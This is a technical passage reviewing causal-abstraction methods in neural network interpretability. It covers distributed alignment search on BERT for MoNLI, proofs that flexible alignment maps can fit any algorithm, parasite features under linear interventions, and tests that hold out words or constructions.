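Later work made the method more precise. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, rely on the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm is a faithful summary of a complicated system. The definition needs a translation τ from states of the network to values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention,

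τ(network after the intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention.

Real networks rarely meet this condition perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For a balanced task with two labels, chance accuracy is about 50%.

Swapping individual units can miss a variable that is spread over several of them. The 2023 paper gives a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its hidden units are

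h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It is always right. Now take the input (0, 1) and copy h₁ from the input (1, 1). If h₁ stood for x₁, the network should now answer "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too small. The two units are just the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back, swapping the first coordinate and rotating again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the answer is "true", as it should be.

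Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. It freezes the network, swaps a fixed number of the rotated coordinates between two inputs, and adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

Applied to a BERT model that solved MoNLI perfectly, the search looked only at the vector of the opening marker, which has 768 coordinates. These are the accuracies with 256 rotated coordinates for each variable, or 128 in the last row:

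| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| negation and the relation between the nouns | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| the relation only | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| the identity of one noun | 88% | 96% | 88% |
| the identity of one noun, within the relation's coordinates | – | 98% | – |

The first row seems to support INFER strongly. In layer 9, some coordinates behave exactly like INFER's relation and others like its check for "not". When the researchers aligned these variables with unrotated coordinates, accuracy was about 50%.

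But the last row shows that the coordinates that seemed to hold the relation split almost perfectly into parts that hold the two nouns separately. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the supposed representation of entailment is a "data structure" containing two word identities. They found the opposite in a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. There, the coordinates for "the first two objects are equal" did not contain a part for the first object; accuracy was about 50%.

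BERT may still compute a general relation from the two nouns after layer 9, or it may use something more like a table. Even "word identity" could be too strong a description, because each new noun in these tests was always a hypernym or hyponym of the noun it was paired with. Coordinates that encoded only how general each noun is would give the same results. If that is all they encode, the data structure is the internal counterpart of the word scorer.

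The paper also describes a search that used random samples of examples, with no separation by noun, and the accuracies in its table come from the data used to fit the rotation. A rotation of 768 coordinates has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 free parameters, while the training set for the full algorithm had 24,000 swaps. The alignment is itself a trained model and can memorise, so a result of 100% on familiar nouns raises the same doubts as a high score on a random split.

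### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this doubt in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible alignment map, not only rotations. They prove that, without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of practically any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that the network has room for the algorithm's variables, that no two inputs produce the same hidden vector, and that each layer has, for every possible answer, a hidden vector that leads to it.

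The idea behind the proof is that if every input produces a unique vector, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its vector, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and supply a vector that makes the network produce that output. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, regardless of what the network computes by itself.

Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on tasks that included completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm's intermediate variable records the order in which the names recur. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on language models with random, untrained weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

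In the main experiments, no sentence appeared in both the data used to fit the map and the data used to test it, but the same names could appear in both. An experiment in their appendix used different names for the two. The flexible map then no longer worked on the random network, but it still worked perfectly on the trained one, where a linear map also did reasonably well. Applying disjoint substitution to the alignment map instead of the model thus separated a real mechanism from one that the map had supplied.

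Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They reply that it is easy to implement an algorithm in this minimal sense, but that a good explanation must also predict behaviour on new inputs. An alignment that holds only for the inputs used to find it therefore explains little. For example, if a child who compares shapes and faces uses a general algorithm for sameness, the child should also be able to compare arrows.

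The two sides are closer than the theorem suggests, because Sutter and colleagues also say that their proof involves extreme overfitting and that generalisation should matter. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) applies this idea by using a model's internal variables to predict whether it will answer unfamiliar kinds of input correctly. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two others may be asked the same question in a different currency.

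Another reply is to allow only linear maps, on the grounds that later layers can easily read information stored that way. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this isn't safe either. Their thought experiment concerns a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly. Someone adds a unit that records the gender of the subject, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but has no effect on anything. Let n be the model's coordinate for grammatical number, so that the two singular nouns have the states (−1, n) and (+1, n). Now swap only the component along the diagonal between the two coordinates. The state for "man" becomes

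(−1, n) + (1, 1) = (0, n + 1).

The number coordinate has moved, although both nouns are singular. If the shift is large enough, the model switches from "is" to "are", and gender appears to control the verb. Sutter, Yao and their co-authors call this a parasite feature, because it combines a direction that only distinguishes inputs with another that affects the output. They found such features in pretrained models when testing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

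They also recount an earlier dispute over interventions that use directions a network normally leaves unused. Defenders of the method replied that using such directions isn't wrong in itself. That reply doesn't cover parasites, because the network does use their steering direction.

Holding out words would not expose a parasite. A swap fitted on "man" and "woman" should work just as well on "king" and "queen", since the unit encodes their gender too. MoNLI offers some protection in another way, because changing lexrel from "reverse" to "forward" should produce "neutral" in a negated sentence but "entailment" in a plain one. A direction that only pushes BERT towards one label therefore can't succeed on both kinds of sentence, though it could succeed on the negated examples alone.

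### Interventions on words the search never saw

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, ran a close equivalent of a disjoint-substitution test on the internals of two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images and text. They first used four methods to find the mechanisms that make verbs agree with real nouns in the model. Then they added embeddings for two invented nouns, "wug" and "wugs", and trained only those embeddings. In one condition, the sentences were the same for both nouns, and only pictures of one or several creatures showed which noun was plural.

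The model chose the right verb for the invented nouns more often than chance, though less often than for real nouns. Interventions found with real nouns also worked on the invented nouns, and their strength followed the same pattern under all four methods, so the mechanism was not tied to the words used to find it. Freezing the model made this outcome more likely, because training could succeed only by moving the new embeddings to places where the existing mechanism would handle them. Grammatical number is also a property of one noun, whereas MoNLI depends on a relation between two.

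*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) holds out grammatical constructions instead of words. It fits the alignment on all but one of a set of related constructions, then compares how well the alignment works on the held-out construction with how well it works on the others.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an unsuccessful search for the carried digit in addition, in two versions of a model. On 64 held-out problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the exact predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The paper presents this as a failure to transfer, but the rates on the problems used for tuning were just as poor, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the search had evidently not found a working alignment even there. The search could fail this way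 because it used a rotation, which can't fit everything as a flexible map can.

For MoNLI, the matching experiment would fit the rotation on families such as trees and boats, then swap vectors between examples about dogs and buildings. It would need both plain and negated sentences, and many chains of nouns such as "poodle", "dog", "mammal", as would a better behavioural test.
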